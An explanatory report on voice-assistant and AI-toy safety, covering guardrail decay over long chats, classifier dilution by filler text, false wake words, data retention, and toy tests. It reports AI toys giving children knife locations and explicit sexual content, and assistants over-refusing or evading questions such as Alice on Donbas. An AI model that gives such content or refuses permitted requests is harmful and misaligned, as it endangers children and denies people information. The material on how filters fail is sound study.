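1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

The chance that a conversation goes wrong is 0.3% over 3 turns and 2.3% over 23 turns, the average length that XiaoIce's makers report. An assistant that holds 100,000 conversations a day would go wrong in about 300 of them if each lasted 3 turns, or about 2,300 if each lasted 23.

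The assumption of independence may understate the risk, because testing single replies can miss problems that develop later in a conversation. In the hostile chats that Xu and colleagues collected, the odds of an unacceptable reply rose by about 15% with each further utterance. If the risk began at 0.1% and grew that fast with every reply, the chance of at least one unacceptable reply in 23 turns would be about 15%, compared with 2.3% if the risk stayed constant. The workers were trying to find each bot's weak spot, so most household conversations should deteriorate much more slowly, if at all. The problem persists in newer models. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that a model's safe first answer doesn't guarantee safe answers later when a user pursues the same harmful aim over many turns. This may be due more to the user's persistence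 than to the length of the conversation.

Ordinary conversations can also get worse as they go on. The model responds to text that includes its own earlier replies, so after agreeing with one bad idea, it is more likely to agree with the next. If a fixed number of failures cluster in this way, they affect fewer conversations than the formula predicts, but the people in those conversations hear several bad replies in a row.

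Filters can also get worse over a long conversation. Chen and colleagues placed a short unsafe text inside increasing amounts of harmless Wikipedia text. On average, the share of unsafe texts that the classifiers caught fell by about 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest versions.

| Classifier | Caught at 256 words | Caught at 1,024 words | Caught at 32,768 words | Safe texts wrongly flagged at 256 words |
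|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 68.9% | 18.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 50.3% | 32.8% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 84.6% | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Meta's LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 14.5% | 7.9% |
| Google's ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 21.6% | 0.0% | 4.3% |

The last length is about that of a short book, and few people chat with a speaker for that long. A conversation of 23 turns, with 15 words from each side per turn, comes to 690 words, so the 1,024-word column is closer to small talk. In that column, the first three classifiers lose only two or three points, while LlamaGuard3 loses more than 28.

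To find the cause, the researchers filled the same space with copies of the unsafe text. The average catch rate fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% when the filler was Wikipedia text. The main problem is therefore that harmless text dilutes the harmful part, which makes the classifier more likely to miss it. Splitting a long text into pieces and checking each one recovered some of the loss.

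That suggests checking only the latest exchange, and some evidence from real chats supports this. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation* (2026) tested the detection method GradSafe, which worked best on a single turn and got steadily worse as the window grew to seven turns. But a window that short can miss replies like Alice's "They must be!" In Xu and colleagues' hostile chats, a classifier that saw several turns did slightly better than one that saw only one. A reasonable compromise is to check the reply together with the remark it answers, and perhaps one or two turns before that.

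A filter can also keep a running score of how risky a conversation has become. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested one version on 750 conversations that gradually turned harmful and 132 harmless ones of the same length. Given one of each, the score ranked the harmful conversation as riskier only about 8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The score treated movement away from the opening topic as a warning sign, and the harmless conversations wandered more. Wandering between topics is normal in small talk, so a filter like this would mostly flag harmless conversations.

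### What a transcript leaves out

Most safety classifiers read text, so a voice assistant has to transcribe speech before checking it. If an unsafe phrase is transcribed incorrectly, the filter can miss it. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ran synthetic spoken dialogues through two versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and both made noticeably more word errors when the unsafe content concerned self-harm.

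A correct transcript also leaves out the speaker's age, a scream in the background and whether a voice is imitating somebody. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) gives the example of sexual content in a child's voice, which is worse than either the words or the voice alone would suggest. Their system uses one model for the sound and another for the transcript, then applies rules for the setting. They report that it is 15% more accurate than Google's Gemini 3 used as a judge, and takes nearly half the time. Their test set covers 17 languages and includes harmless recordings chosen to cause false alarms, such as a siren in a film. These recordings matter because a smart speaker is often in the same room as a television.

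A filter also has to be fast. A chat program can delete a sentence after showing it, but a speaker can't take back what it has said. The maker can have the filter check the whole reply first, which makes everyone wait, or check it in parts, which risks stopping halfway through a sentence. Faster checking can also be less accurate. The version of Qwen3Guard that checks text as it arrives caught slightly fewer of the short unsafe texts than the standard version, and wrongly flagged 21.5% of safe ones instead of 15.3%.

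*VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) describes a small model that screens speech directly in less than 100 milliseconds, which is fast enough for conversation. It was 99.16% accurate on its developers' own test data. But if it misjudged harmful and harmless speech at the same rate, and one remark in 1,000 was harmful, about nine out of ten of its alarms would be false. The paper lists background noise and the range of languages among the model's remaining limits, and both vary considerably between households.

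### What to say instead

After a filter blocks a reply, the assistant still has to say something. XiaoIce gives a prewritten fallback reply when it finds no acceptable candidate, a component fails or takes too long, or the user's remark contains improper content. If a topic is missing from its store, it might say, "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?"

That is a pleasant way to cover a gap in its knowledge of films, but it would be a poor answer to a remark that XiaoIce had blocked, because it invites the user to continue. A maker therefore needs to keep the reason for each fallback, so that the assistant can ask the user to repeat the question after a time-out but clearly refuse a dangerous request.

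Xu and colleagues compared two kinds of fallback by training them into their chatbot. One was an apology for not knowing what to say, and the other was a new subject picked at random from 1,087 safe ones. People preferred the original bot to the apologetic one by 60% to 40%, but its lead over the bot that changed the subject was not statistically significant. A random subject at least gives the user something to talk about, but it can also sound absurd or callous, as when a bot answers "I hate everyone" by bringing up a party-supply store.

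Fallback replies are hardest to get right when users are abusive. The Stanford AI Lab estimates that more than 10% of conversations with Chirpy Cardinal contained profanity or openly offensive language. Earlier studies had mostly asked people in laboratories which replies they considered suitable. The Stanford team instead had the bot try different replies on actual offensive users, and measured how many offended again, how many turns passed before they did, and how long the conversation lasted if they didn't.

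| Strategy | Example | Repeat offenses |
|---|---|---|
| Decline and change the subject | "I'd rather not talk about that. So, who's your favorite musician?" | Up to 53% fewer |
| Add the user's name to that reply | "I'd rather not talk about that, Peter." | About 6% fewer again |
| Show empathy | "Sorry to disappoint." | 3% fewer |
| Ask for the reason | "Why would you say that?" | 3% more |
| Hit back | "That's a very suggestive thing to say." | No significant change |

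Changing the subject clearly worked best. The team had hoped that asking why would make people reflect on their behavior, but it mostly gave them another chance to be rude. A question about music gives them something else to answer. The large effect and natural setting make this better evidence than a survey, but it only covers behavior within one conversation, and someone who stops may be just as abusive the next evening.

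Most voice assistants have a female voice by default, and the Stanford researchers also warn that one that answers every insult by politely changing the subject could reinforce the idea that women should do the same. Their experiment didn't measure this effect. Refusing more firmly before changing the subject might avoid the problem, but the milder empathetic wording got slightly better results. Xu and colleagues cite another study in which people's views of the most appropriate reply depended on the kind of offense, which is a reason not to use the same reply for everything from mild swearing to sexual harassment.

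### Reports from users

The last layer, user flagging, works only after someone has heard a bad reply. In its apology, Yandex promised to block the replies users flagged. Bilenko went further, telling Chatbots Magazine that the flags would help Yandex's algorithms teach Alice to avoid similar answers.

Blocking one exact reply is quick and reliable, but Alice could express the same idea in other words. Blocking a reply such as "They must be!" also removes it from conversations where it is fine, which is most of them. Teaching a model to avoid similar replies solves more of the problem if the model learns what was wrong. To learn that, it needs the user's remark as well as the reply, so the maker has to store at least part of the conversation.

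If users flagged one in ten of the 50 unsafe replies in the earlier example, the maker would learn of only five. Pranksters can flag good replies too, so somebody has to review the reports before the system learns from them.

Users can't report the 9,990 good replies that the filter blocked, because they never heard them. A maker that relies on user reports will therefore see its filter's misses but not its false alarms, and will tend to make the filter stricter over time. The maker can find the false alarms by logging what the filter blocks and having people review a random sample. The VoiceSHIELD-Small paper recommends recording every decision with its confidence level, which would make such a review possible.

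### When the assistant avoids the question

An overly strict filter can refuse harmless requests. *Defensive M2S* (2026) cites earlier research on language models that refused safe requests merely because the wording resembled that of harmful ones. A voice assistant could likewise refuse a question about killing weeds or shooting a film. The user can't see which word caused the refusal and may conclude that the assistant is stupid.

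Sometimes the maker wants the assistant to avoid a question. In 2024, Valery Fadeyev complained that Alice wouldn't say who Donbas belongs to. Krainov, by then Yandex's director of AI development, replied at the same event that mistakes were tolerable on some topics, but that on others the company could face criminal prosecution. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe, he added, "Avoiding an answer is the best thing we can do right now", because a wrong answer would most likely get the assistant banned.

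Those penalties make the decision easy to understand. If a wrong answer harms Yandex 1,000 times as much as an evasive one, Alice should answer only when the chance of being wrong is below 0.1%. No language model is that reliable on a disputed subject. But this calculation includes only harm to Yandex. The filter neither protects nor informs listeners who want to know what happened in Bucha, where Russian troops killed civilians in 2022.

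Alice's critics didn't agree on what it should have said. Fadeyev praised ChatGPT for presenting both sides. Igor Ashmanov, another member of the council, argued that companies were marketing these assistants as companions for children, and that a child should get only one answer. An answer that satisfied Ashmanov would have lacked the discussion Fadeyev liked. A better classifier can't settle a dispute like this. Changing the subject displeases both sides, but it doesn't favor either.

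Caution can also change an assistant's manner. Bylieva (2021), in *How Human Communication Influences Virtual Personal Assistants*, compared Alice's answers to tricky questions in 2017 and 2020. Alice had become better at answering correctly and avoiding subjects that might offend, and its answers were more modest and less concerned with gender. It was also more reluctant to give opinions or joke freely, and had started to make excuses and promise to improve. Yandex may have used filters, new training data or rewritten replies to make these changes, but the comparison doesn't show which. Many users would welcome the changes after the answers about shooting people, but Yandex had advertised Alice in 2017 as an assistant with a distinct personality and a sense of humor.

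## Accidental activation, misheard speech and stored conversations

A filter can check only the words it receives. Some of those words weren't meant for the assistant, and others were misheard. The assistant's maker may also store the words long after the conversation ends.

### One mistake in a million

A smart speaker's microphones are always on, but the device streams audio to the maker's servers only after a small detector inside it matches a sound to the wake word. A false activation, which Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* calls a "false wake", happens when the detector matches some other sound to the wake word.

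The most useful recent figures come from a lawsuit against Amazon. In its *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington cites evidence that an Alexa device decides about 2.4 million times a month whether to wake, or nearly once a second. About one decision in a million is a false activation:

2,400,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2.4 false activations a month

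The plaintiffs' evidence also pointed to an average of one to three false activations per device per month. The order puts false activations at about 1% of recordings. This is far higher than one in a million because that rate is a share of all the device's decisions about whether to wake, and nearly all of those occur when nobody is talking to Alexa and nothing is recorded. Amazon declined to call false activations "very rare" in public because most people would eventually experience one.

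The second check on Amazon's servers prevents some odd replies, but by then the device has already sent the audio. *LeakyPick* (2020), a study of how to detect such transmissions, therefore counted a word as mistaken for the wake word if it triggered the device's own detector, even if the servers then rejected it.

### 134 hours of television

*When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known independent test. The researchers put seven speakers in an insulated cabinet and played them 134 hours of television shows, with more than a million words of dialogue. They ran the test twice in the United States and twice in Britain. A camera recorded when the speakers lit up, and the researchers also checked network traffic and the activation logs that Amazon and Google keep.

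The study's highest reported rate was a peak of 0.95 false activations an hour. In the two American runs, the worst speaker, Harman Kardon's Invoke, activated at 54 different points in the shows. Its rate was between 0.2 and 0.4 an hour, depending on how many of those points triggered it in both runs. Most activations were short, but on some devices a tenth of them lasted 10 seconds or more, long enough to record a sentence or two of a private conversation.

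Owners would have trouble learning which phrases to avoid, because most passages that had woken a speaker woke it less than a quarter of the time when the researchers replayed them. The choice of wake word also mattered. Echo Dots woke by mistake less often when set to "Alexa" than a second-generation model did when set to "Echo". The study found little sign of secret recording, since the lights on the Amazon and Google speakers matched the companies' logs for at least 96% of false activations.

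*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) tested 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers and found hundreds of sounds that activated them by mistake. It also generated new triggers by searching a pronouncing dictionary for words that differ from the wake word by only a few sounds. Earlier researchers had found that "cocaine noodles" could be mistaken for "OK Google".

With four hours of television a day, the Invoke would have woken by mistake about 24 to 48 times a month, 10 to 20 times the average of 2.4 in the Amazon case. Detectors may have improved since 2020, but the Amazon average also includes speakers in quiet rooms. The court noted that a household could have false wakes every day if someone in it is called Alexa or drives a Lexus.

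### When the microphone stays open

Having to say "Alexa" before every remark would spoil a conversation. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* describes Follow Up Mode, which lets people keep talking without repeating the wake word and, on some devices, interrupt Alexa. Amazon turns the mode on for compatible devices when a customer joins Alexa+. A light shows when people can speak without the wake word and when the device is recording audio to send to the cloud.

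With follow-up listening, an assistant can pick up speech that doesn't resemble the wake word. The microphone would have to reopen 22 times in a conversation of 23 turns, the average for XiaoIce. If it picked up a remark meant for somebody else one time in 20, a conversation of that length would include about one such remark, compared with about one in every ten three-turn exchanges.

The best evidence on what a microphone picks up without a wake word comes from *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026), a study of a German-language smartwatch health assistant for older and chronically ill people. The watch listens when a user touches the display, or after it asks a question, such as whether the user has had enough to drink. Over six months, the assistant failed to match 6% to 7% of requests to anything it could do. The researchers labeled 3,030 different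 utterances from this group and found that 70.56% were unintended, including fragments of radio or television and remarks to other people. If that share held for all the unmatched requests, roughly 4% to 5% of everything the watch treated as a request was not meant for it.

Schneider and colleagues then trained small classifiers to recognize the unintended speech. Applied to 1,000 unmatched utterances, one of the best would behave roughly like this:

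| | Passed on | Ignored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant for the assistant | 265 | 29 | 294 |
| Not meant for it | 62 | 644 | 706 |

The small classifiers did better than the three language models in the test and were much faster. But an assistant built for tasks has an advantage, because speech that matches none of its functions is less likely to be meant for it. An assistant that chats about anything can't use that clue. "I told him he'd be late" could be addressed to the assistant or to a husband across the table, and a small-talk module can reply to it either way. A muttered remark can also set off a task. *Reject or Not?* (2025) gives the example of someone mumbling 今天真冷 ("it's really cold today") and the assistant taking this as a thermostat command.

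### Cups and buttons

Even when people mean to talk to the assistant, small talk is harder to recognize than commands. A weather skill can check a place name against a list of towns and choose "Menlo Park" over "men lo park". In open conversation, people may mention any film, neighbor or illness, so there is no list of valid remarks to check against.

Khatri and colleagues illustrate the problem with the unfinished sentence "Alexa, I love ...". "The Godfather" is a likely ending if the person has been talking about movies, and "The Beatles" if the subject was music. A recognizer weighs how well each candidate fits the sound against how likely those words are:

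*P*(words | sound) ∝ *P*(sound | words) × *P*(words)

The smartwatch assistant confused *Tassen* (cups) with *Tasten* (buttons). Suppose somebody says "Ich habe meine Tassen kaputt gemacht" ("I broke my cups"), and the sound fits *Tasten* slightly better, by 0.6 to 0.4. If the recognizer assigns both words the same prior probability, it will choose *Tasten*, and the small-talk module may offer sympathy for a broken keyboard. If the conversation has been about coffee, the recognizer might assign prior probabilities of 0.8 to *Tassen* and 0.2 to *Tasten*. The scores are then 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for *Tassen* and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for *Tasten*, so it correctly chooses *Tassen*.

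Engineers usually measure such mistakes by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number the person spoke. One wrong word out of six is an error rate of 17%, but here the wrong word was what the sentence was about. Amazon's Alexa Prize staff therefore also measured an entity error rate, a rough measure of how well the system recognizes names. Between the start of the program and the 2018 contest, they cut word errors by 55% and entity errors by 34%. Recognition of names improved less, although a socialbot depends on names to find something to say. These are relative reductions, and a 55% cut could take the error rate from 20% to 9% or from 40% to 18%, so readers can't tell from these figures how often the bots still misheard people.

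Users can often catch a misheard command from the response. Amazon gives the example of Alexa mistaking a request for the weather in Austin for one about Boston, and a forecast that mentions Boston reveals the error. In small talk, the reply may not reveal the error. If the recognizer turns "I can't sleep" into "I can sleep", the assistant may reply that rest is important and it's glad to hear it. The user hears a fluent but slightly insensitive reply and can't tell that a transcription error caused it.

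A recognition error also stays in the conversation history, which the model uses to compose later replies. Gabriel and colleagues found that their generative models were "very sensitive" to errors there and trained them on simulated errors to make them more robust. Annotators judged 9.5% of the five finalists' replies in that contest irrelevant or inappropriate, but that figure covers all causes, not just recognition errors. People who judge replies from the transcript alone can miss these errors because the reply fits the misrecognized text.

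Two teams in the 2018 contest had their bots ask the user to clarify when the recognizer's confidence was low. This works if it happens rarely, but frequent requests are tiresome. Another team, Gunrock, searched a database on the current topic for similar-sounding names. This can correct a misheard movie title, but not the name of the user's brother.

### What the transcripts contain

Small talk invites people to discuss their feelings, health and relationships, which reveals more about them than requests for timers do. One Alexa Prize team, Tartan, found that about 20% of what users said concerned personal experience. The 2019–20 contest alone produced more than 240,000 hours of conversation. For the 2018 contest, human annotators read about 15,000 conversations turn by turn to judge the bots' replies.

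In July 2018, Amazon discovered that a hacker in China had attacked one of the student-built socialbots. Dastin reports, citing people familiar with the incident, that the attack compromised a digital key that could have unlocked transcripts of the bot's conversations, which didn't include users' names. Amazon disabled the bot and made the students rebuild it with better security. The company acknowledged the attack but said it had not affected internal systems or any data that could identify customers. Dastin's sources didn't know who the hacker was, and his report doesn't establish that anyone read the transcripts.

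Removing the account holder's name may not make a conversation anonymous, because people mention their relatives, employers and doctors. Before releasing 3,030 short utterances from the smartwatch, Schneider's team replaced names, addresses and local businesses by hand. Doing the same for a contest with millions of interactions would take far more work.

In December 2018, Amazon admitted that "human error" had given a customer in Germany access to another user's voice recordings. Recordings are harder to anonymize than text because friends can recognize the speaker.

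### From "do not send" to "don't save"

A maker can avoid some of these risks by processing speech on the device. Amazon offered this as an option called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" until March 28, 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*, the option worked on only three Echo models, in English and in the United States, and Amazon said that less than 0.03% of customers used it. The company ended it because its new generative AI features rely on cloud processing. It moved the remaining users to "Don't save recordings", which is weaker because Amazon still receives the audio before deleting it.

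Amazon's privacy pages now describe these choices:

| Setting | Voice recordings | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic deletion | Kept until the customer deletes them | Kept until the customer deletes them |
| Delete after 3 or 18 months | Deleted that long after the last request in a chat | Deleted at the same time |
| Don't save recordings | Deleted after processing | Deleted 30 days after the last interaction in a chat |

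The first row matches what Amazon told US Senator Chris Coons some years ago, according to TechRadar's *Amazon Alexa stores voice recordings for as long as it likes*. In the other two rows, the retention period starts at the last request in a chat, so early remarks in a long-running conversation can stay in storage for longer.

After a user deletes a chat, Amazon may still keep records of the actions Alexa took and facts the user shared, as well as any systems already trained on the data. It also keeps a copy of the text when a user reports a problem or gives a thumbs-down, so people who flag a bad reply give up some control over that conversation. According to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*, customers can't delete their history by voice with Alexa+ and must use the app or the settings page, although the older Alexa accepted "Delete what I just said."

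### People who never agreed to the terms

Plaintiffs in a lawsuit that began in 2019 alleged that devices with Google Assistant had recorded people who had neither said "Hey Google" nor pressed a button, and that some recordings had gone to outside contractors. A federal judge gave final approval to a $68 million settlement on October 13, 2026. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports about 1.49 million claims. Buyers of the devices should get roughly $18 to $56 each, and people in the privacy group about $2 to $10. Google denies wrongdoing, and the settlement doesn't decide whether the allegations were true. Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a similar case in December 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026).

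Amazon has kept fighting its case, and the order of March 31, 2026 addresses other people in the home. The judge dismissed the consumer-protection claim, partly because Amazon had disclosed that false wakes occur. But he allowed three people who had not registered a device themselves to continue with wiretap claims, which concern intercepting conversations without consent.

One of them, Lorlie Tesoriero, lived with an Alexa device that her husband had set up. The judge reasoned that people who speak to Alexa on purpose consent to being recorded, because the device can't work otherwise. A false wake, by contrast, records a conversation meant to stay within the household. Amazon wrote its terms to cover everyone who uses Alexa under an account, but the judge held that they did not bind Tesoriero on these claims. Her claim under Washington law covers only recordings from before she sued in 2021,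 because after that she knew about false wakes and kept living with the device.

The order doesn't discuss follow-up listening. If Alexa+ picks up a visitor's remark during someone else's chat, the visitor seems closer to Tesoriero's position than to that of a person giving a command, but a court might decide that the light on the device was enough warning.

Fewer such disputes may reach court in future. Law360's *Amazon Revives Arbitration Clause, Bars Class Actions* reports that new conditions of use send most customers' claims to private arbitration and bar class actions. However, if other courts follow the reasoning in Tesoriero's case, those conditions may not bind household members who never accepted them.

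## Children, medical questions and people in distress

Children are among the people who never accepted an assistant's terms, and a shared speaker often can't detect when a child is talking. A phone usually belongs to one person, but a kitchen speaker answers whoever says the wake word, and someone else may ask the follow-up question.

A maker can ask families to register their voices or estimate a speaker's age from the sound, as Zhou and colleagues did for XiaoIce. But an age classifier has little information when the whole remark is "tell me a story". Suppose that 200 of a household's 1,000 remarks come from children. If the classifier recognizes 90% of these and mistakes 5% of the adults' remarks for children's, it misclassifies 20 children's remarks and 40 adults' remarks. If it classifies each remark separately, a child who talks for 20 turns gets about two replies meant for adults.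 Classifying the conversation as a whole would help, unless someone of a different age takes over partway through.

The cautious choice is to treat every user as a child until there is good evidence otherwise, but then adults get evasive answers about wine or contraception. Even if the assistant estimates the speaker's age correctly, a young child may also be listening.

Knowing the user's age doesn't solve the problem either. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tested language models in conversations where another model played a child who kept asking follow-up questions. The answers often got worse as the conversation went on, even from models that had scored well on single questions. Telling a model the child's age did not significantly change its largest drop in quality. Real children may be less persistent, so the drops could be smaller at home.

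### A coin and a socket

In 2021, Alexa offered a child a dangerous challenge involving a coin and an electrical socket. The answer came from the web, not from a socialbot, although people often cite the case as a chatbot failure. A filter on the small-talk module alone would therefore not have checked it.

Asking for a challenge is playful and much closer to small talk than to a factual question, but a search engine can still find pages that match the request. Some of those pages may describe a dare only to warn parents about it, and a system that reads out the description without the warning ends up suggesting the dare. Estimating the user's age would have only partly solved the problem, since the challenge could have electrocuted an adult too. The safer design is to check every reply just before the device says it, whichever component produced it.

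### "How old are you?"

The September 2026 complaint about Alexa is different because nothing Alexa reportedly said was dangerous in itself. Ghosh reports the account of a mother of three who posts on TikTok as Kaylinn. She said her son, who was almost five, had been asking an Echo Show about Pokémon and the video game character Sonic when Alexa remarked that he really liked Pokémon, then asked his age, his name and whether he had brothers or sisters. She called the questions "too personal" and said she was getting rid of the device.

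The evidence is one parent's retelling, so the exact wording and what came before it are uncertain. The behavior is plausible, though, because friendly adults ask children the same questions at parties, and small-talk systems have often used questions to keep a conversation going. Chirpy Cardinal, for example, favored replies that contained a question.

Questions about a child's name, age and siblings are harmless when a relative asks them, but a company's device that asks them is collecting personal information. The US children's privacy law, COPPA, generally requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting such information from children under 13, if the services are aimed at those children or their operators know that a user is under 13. This makes "How old are you?" an awkward question for a general-purpose speaker, because the answer is personal information but is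 also one way to find out that the rule applies. Asking about siblings doesn't serve that purpose. A maker could let the assistant talk about Pokémon for as long as the child likes and still block questions about names, schools and families.

### Four toys in 2025

The clearest recent tests of open conversation with children come from AI toys, which are dolls, stuffed animals and small robots that use a language model to hold spoken conversations. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four of these toys on behalf of the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund. One, Robot MINI, couldn't stay online long enough to test. The researchers asked the other three about dangerous objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, first in short exchanges and then in conversations lasting 10 minutes to an hour.

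| Toy | Dangerous household objects | Mature topics in longer chats | When it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket | Declined most questions, but gave a place to look for plastic bags | Kept to its limits | Whenever it is on |
| Miko 3, a small robot | Declined most questions, but gave places to look for matches and plastic bags | Remembered too little to hold a long chat | After its wake word, and for 10 seconds after the user stops speaking |
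| FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear | Gave places to look for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed sex in explicit detail | While the user holds down a button in its paw |

Kumma had the weakest filter but the safest microphone for privacy, so a parent who chose a toy on privacy grounds could have ended up with the one that had the worst conversations. The rocket, which behaved best in conversation, recorded everything said near it and surprised the researchers by joining in when they were talking to each other.

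All three toys tended to avoid mature subjects early in a conversation, but they differed in longer chats. Kumma, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, discussed a sexual topic that a researcher had mentioned in increasing detail and introduced further topics that nobody had asked about. In Dinan and colleagues' terms, it started as a yea-sayer and became an instigator.

OpenAI had described the general problem that August, saying its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of a model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. Miko 3 avoided this partly because it kept so little of the conversation. It could not recall a researcher's favorite color from one remark to the next, except in a "Let's Chat" mode that kept a few remarks at a time. Such a toy is duller to talk to, but a user can't lead it gradually toward a forbidden subject.

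Some replies gave dangerous information along with a safety warning. Kumma named the kitchen drawer and the knife block as places to find knives, then told the researchers to ask an adult for help. When they switched Kumma to a model from the French company Mistral, it said that matches were for grown-ups and then explained in four steps how to light one. An automatic check that looks for safety language might pass both replies, even though a four-year-old would probably remember where to find the knives.

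Miko 3 also sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", the abbreviated name of a shooting game intended for players aged 17 and over. When one researcher said, "Hey Miko, dance," the robot described a dance move in that game. This happened with several researchers, including when they had set the user's age to five.

The tests show what these toys could say to a child, but they don't estimate how often the toys would say it. The researchers were adults who steered the conversations, and Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. The toys also gave different answers on different occasions.

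### Seven more in 2026

PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, had filters that weakened during a conversation. Both talked explicitly about sex and suggested places to look for hazardous household objects, and the panda produced a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Alilo markets the bunny for children as young as three. The bunny failed for the second year in a row, although the company had told NBC News in December 2025 that it was carrying out a rigorous review.

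FoloToy suspended sales of its AI toys after the 2025 findings, and a year later its Kumma bear had improved and cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. This is the most encouraging result in either report because it suggests that the decline over a long chat is avoidable, which also makes Alilo's second failure harder to excuse.

NBC News tested three of Amazon's top-ranking AI toys that November. According to TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026), the Smile Leizi AI Companion kept switching from English to Mandarin, and Fitkol's B.B. Hue, a rabbit sold as an educational toy, misspelled "apple". The third, a plush cat called the Contixo Pixie-Paw, described historical atrocities in graphic detail.

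*AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes some of what the cat told the testers. The cat said that the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar involved mass killings, village burnings and rape, and it described the Soviet massacre of Polish prisoners in World War II. The advertising offered "storytelling, learning & safe roleplay" for children as young as three. Much of what the cat said about Myanmar would be acceptable for a 16-year-old studying history, but like the socialbot's line about Santa Claus, it is unsuitable for young children. A filter that looks only for false or hateful statements would miss it.

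### 27% of replies, 4% of parents

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media for families, tested Miko 3 and two other toys, Grem and Bondu, for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Its researchers used accounts with stated ages of 6 to 13, asking set questions and also playing freely. They rated 27% of the replies as unsuitable for children, counting content about self-harm and drugs, risky advice and unsafe roleplay.

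In the organization's survey, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate. Common Sense Media concludes that the actual rate is much higher. Parents surely miss a lot, and a third said they weren't sure. But the 27% from testing is a share of replies, while the 4% is a share of families. If 27% of replies in everyday play were unsuitable and the failures were independent, about 96% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one. Nearly every family would then get an unsuitable reply within minutes. It's more likely that the test questions were harder than ordinary play and that parents also missed many bad replies. The true rate probably lies between the two figures, which is a very wide range.

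### Amazon clears its shelves

On November 23, 2026, more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for children under 16 until independent tests showed that they were safe. The groups had found over 50 such toys on Amazon's US site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but elsewhere gave its age range as 16 to 18.

Amazon acted within about ten days. On December 2, the children's advocacy group Fairplay announced that the company was "far along" in removing most toys with AI chatbots (Tangermann, 2026, *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*). The removed products included toys from Miko, Curio, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo, Contixo and Fitkol (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Fairplay said that Amazon had missed a few and that AI companions marketed to adults were still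 on sale.

Amazon now requires brands to get approval before they list an AI toy. The toys must have content filters and parental controls, and parents must be able to review and delete a child's data. Whether this works will depend on how Amazon checks the filters. TechSpot notes that sellers in categories with this kind of screening can sometimes qualify by carrying extra liability insurance or having their goods tested. Insurance pays only after something has gone wrong, and a test of short questions wouldn't be much better, because the AI toy Kumma usually tried to change the subject in short exchanges in 2025.

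The removals also included toys that had done fairly well. Miko told Newsweek that PIRG's 2026 report had named it the platform with the most consistent safety guardrails, and PIRG's researchers noted improvements in the Miko 3. Amazon appears to have removed a product category instead of ranking toys by their results. That is easier to defend while there is no agreed test, but it does little to reward careful makers.

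Two US states have gone further. California's four-year moratorium on making and selling certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16 starts on January 1, 2027. New York's five-year moratorium covers certain chatbot toys for children aged 12 and younger and starts on February 22. The European Union's AI Act bans voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behavior in children, according to Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back*. It's unclear whether Kumma's answer about knives would count, since it gave their location but also advised asking an adult.

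### Why a speaker is a harder case

Several of the toys failed even though they were an easier case than a general assistant. A toy maker knows that its main user is a child, so it can block sex, weapons and drugs entirely, and few buyers will complain. A general assistant also has to help adults, such as one who asks where the matches are during a power cut.

Alexa and Alice might fail at a different rate from the toys. Toy companies are often small and rent their language model from a larger company, while Amazon and Yandex control far more of their own systems. OpenAI told PIRG that its rules require companies using its models to "keep minors safe", and that it gives them tools for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues couldn't establish whether the toy makers were required to use those tools or whether they used them. The toy tests are therefore more useful for deciding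 how to test a household speaker than for estimating how often it would fail. Anyone testing one should include long conversations, set the age to a young child's, and repeat the same questions on different days.

A speaker can also do more than most toys. The toys in these tests gave bad advice or collected data, whereas an assistant connected to a kettle, a front door or a shopping account can carry out a child's request. Amazon's new requirements cover AI toys but not general-purpose speakers.

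### Four chances to get a medical answer wrong

Adults are also vulnerable when they ask about their health. In a 2018 study by Timothy Bickmore and colleagues, one participant took an alarm set by Siri as permission to drink while on OxyContin. That version of Siri predated large language models, and a current assistant would be much more likely to recognize the question and warn against drinking. But a safe outcome depends on more than the model's medical knowledge.

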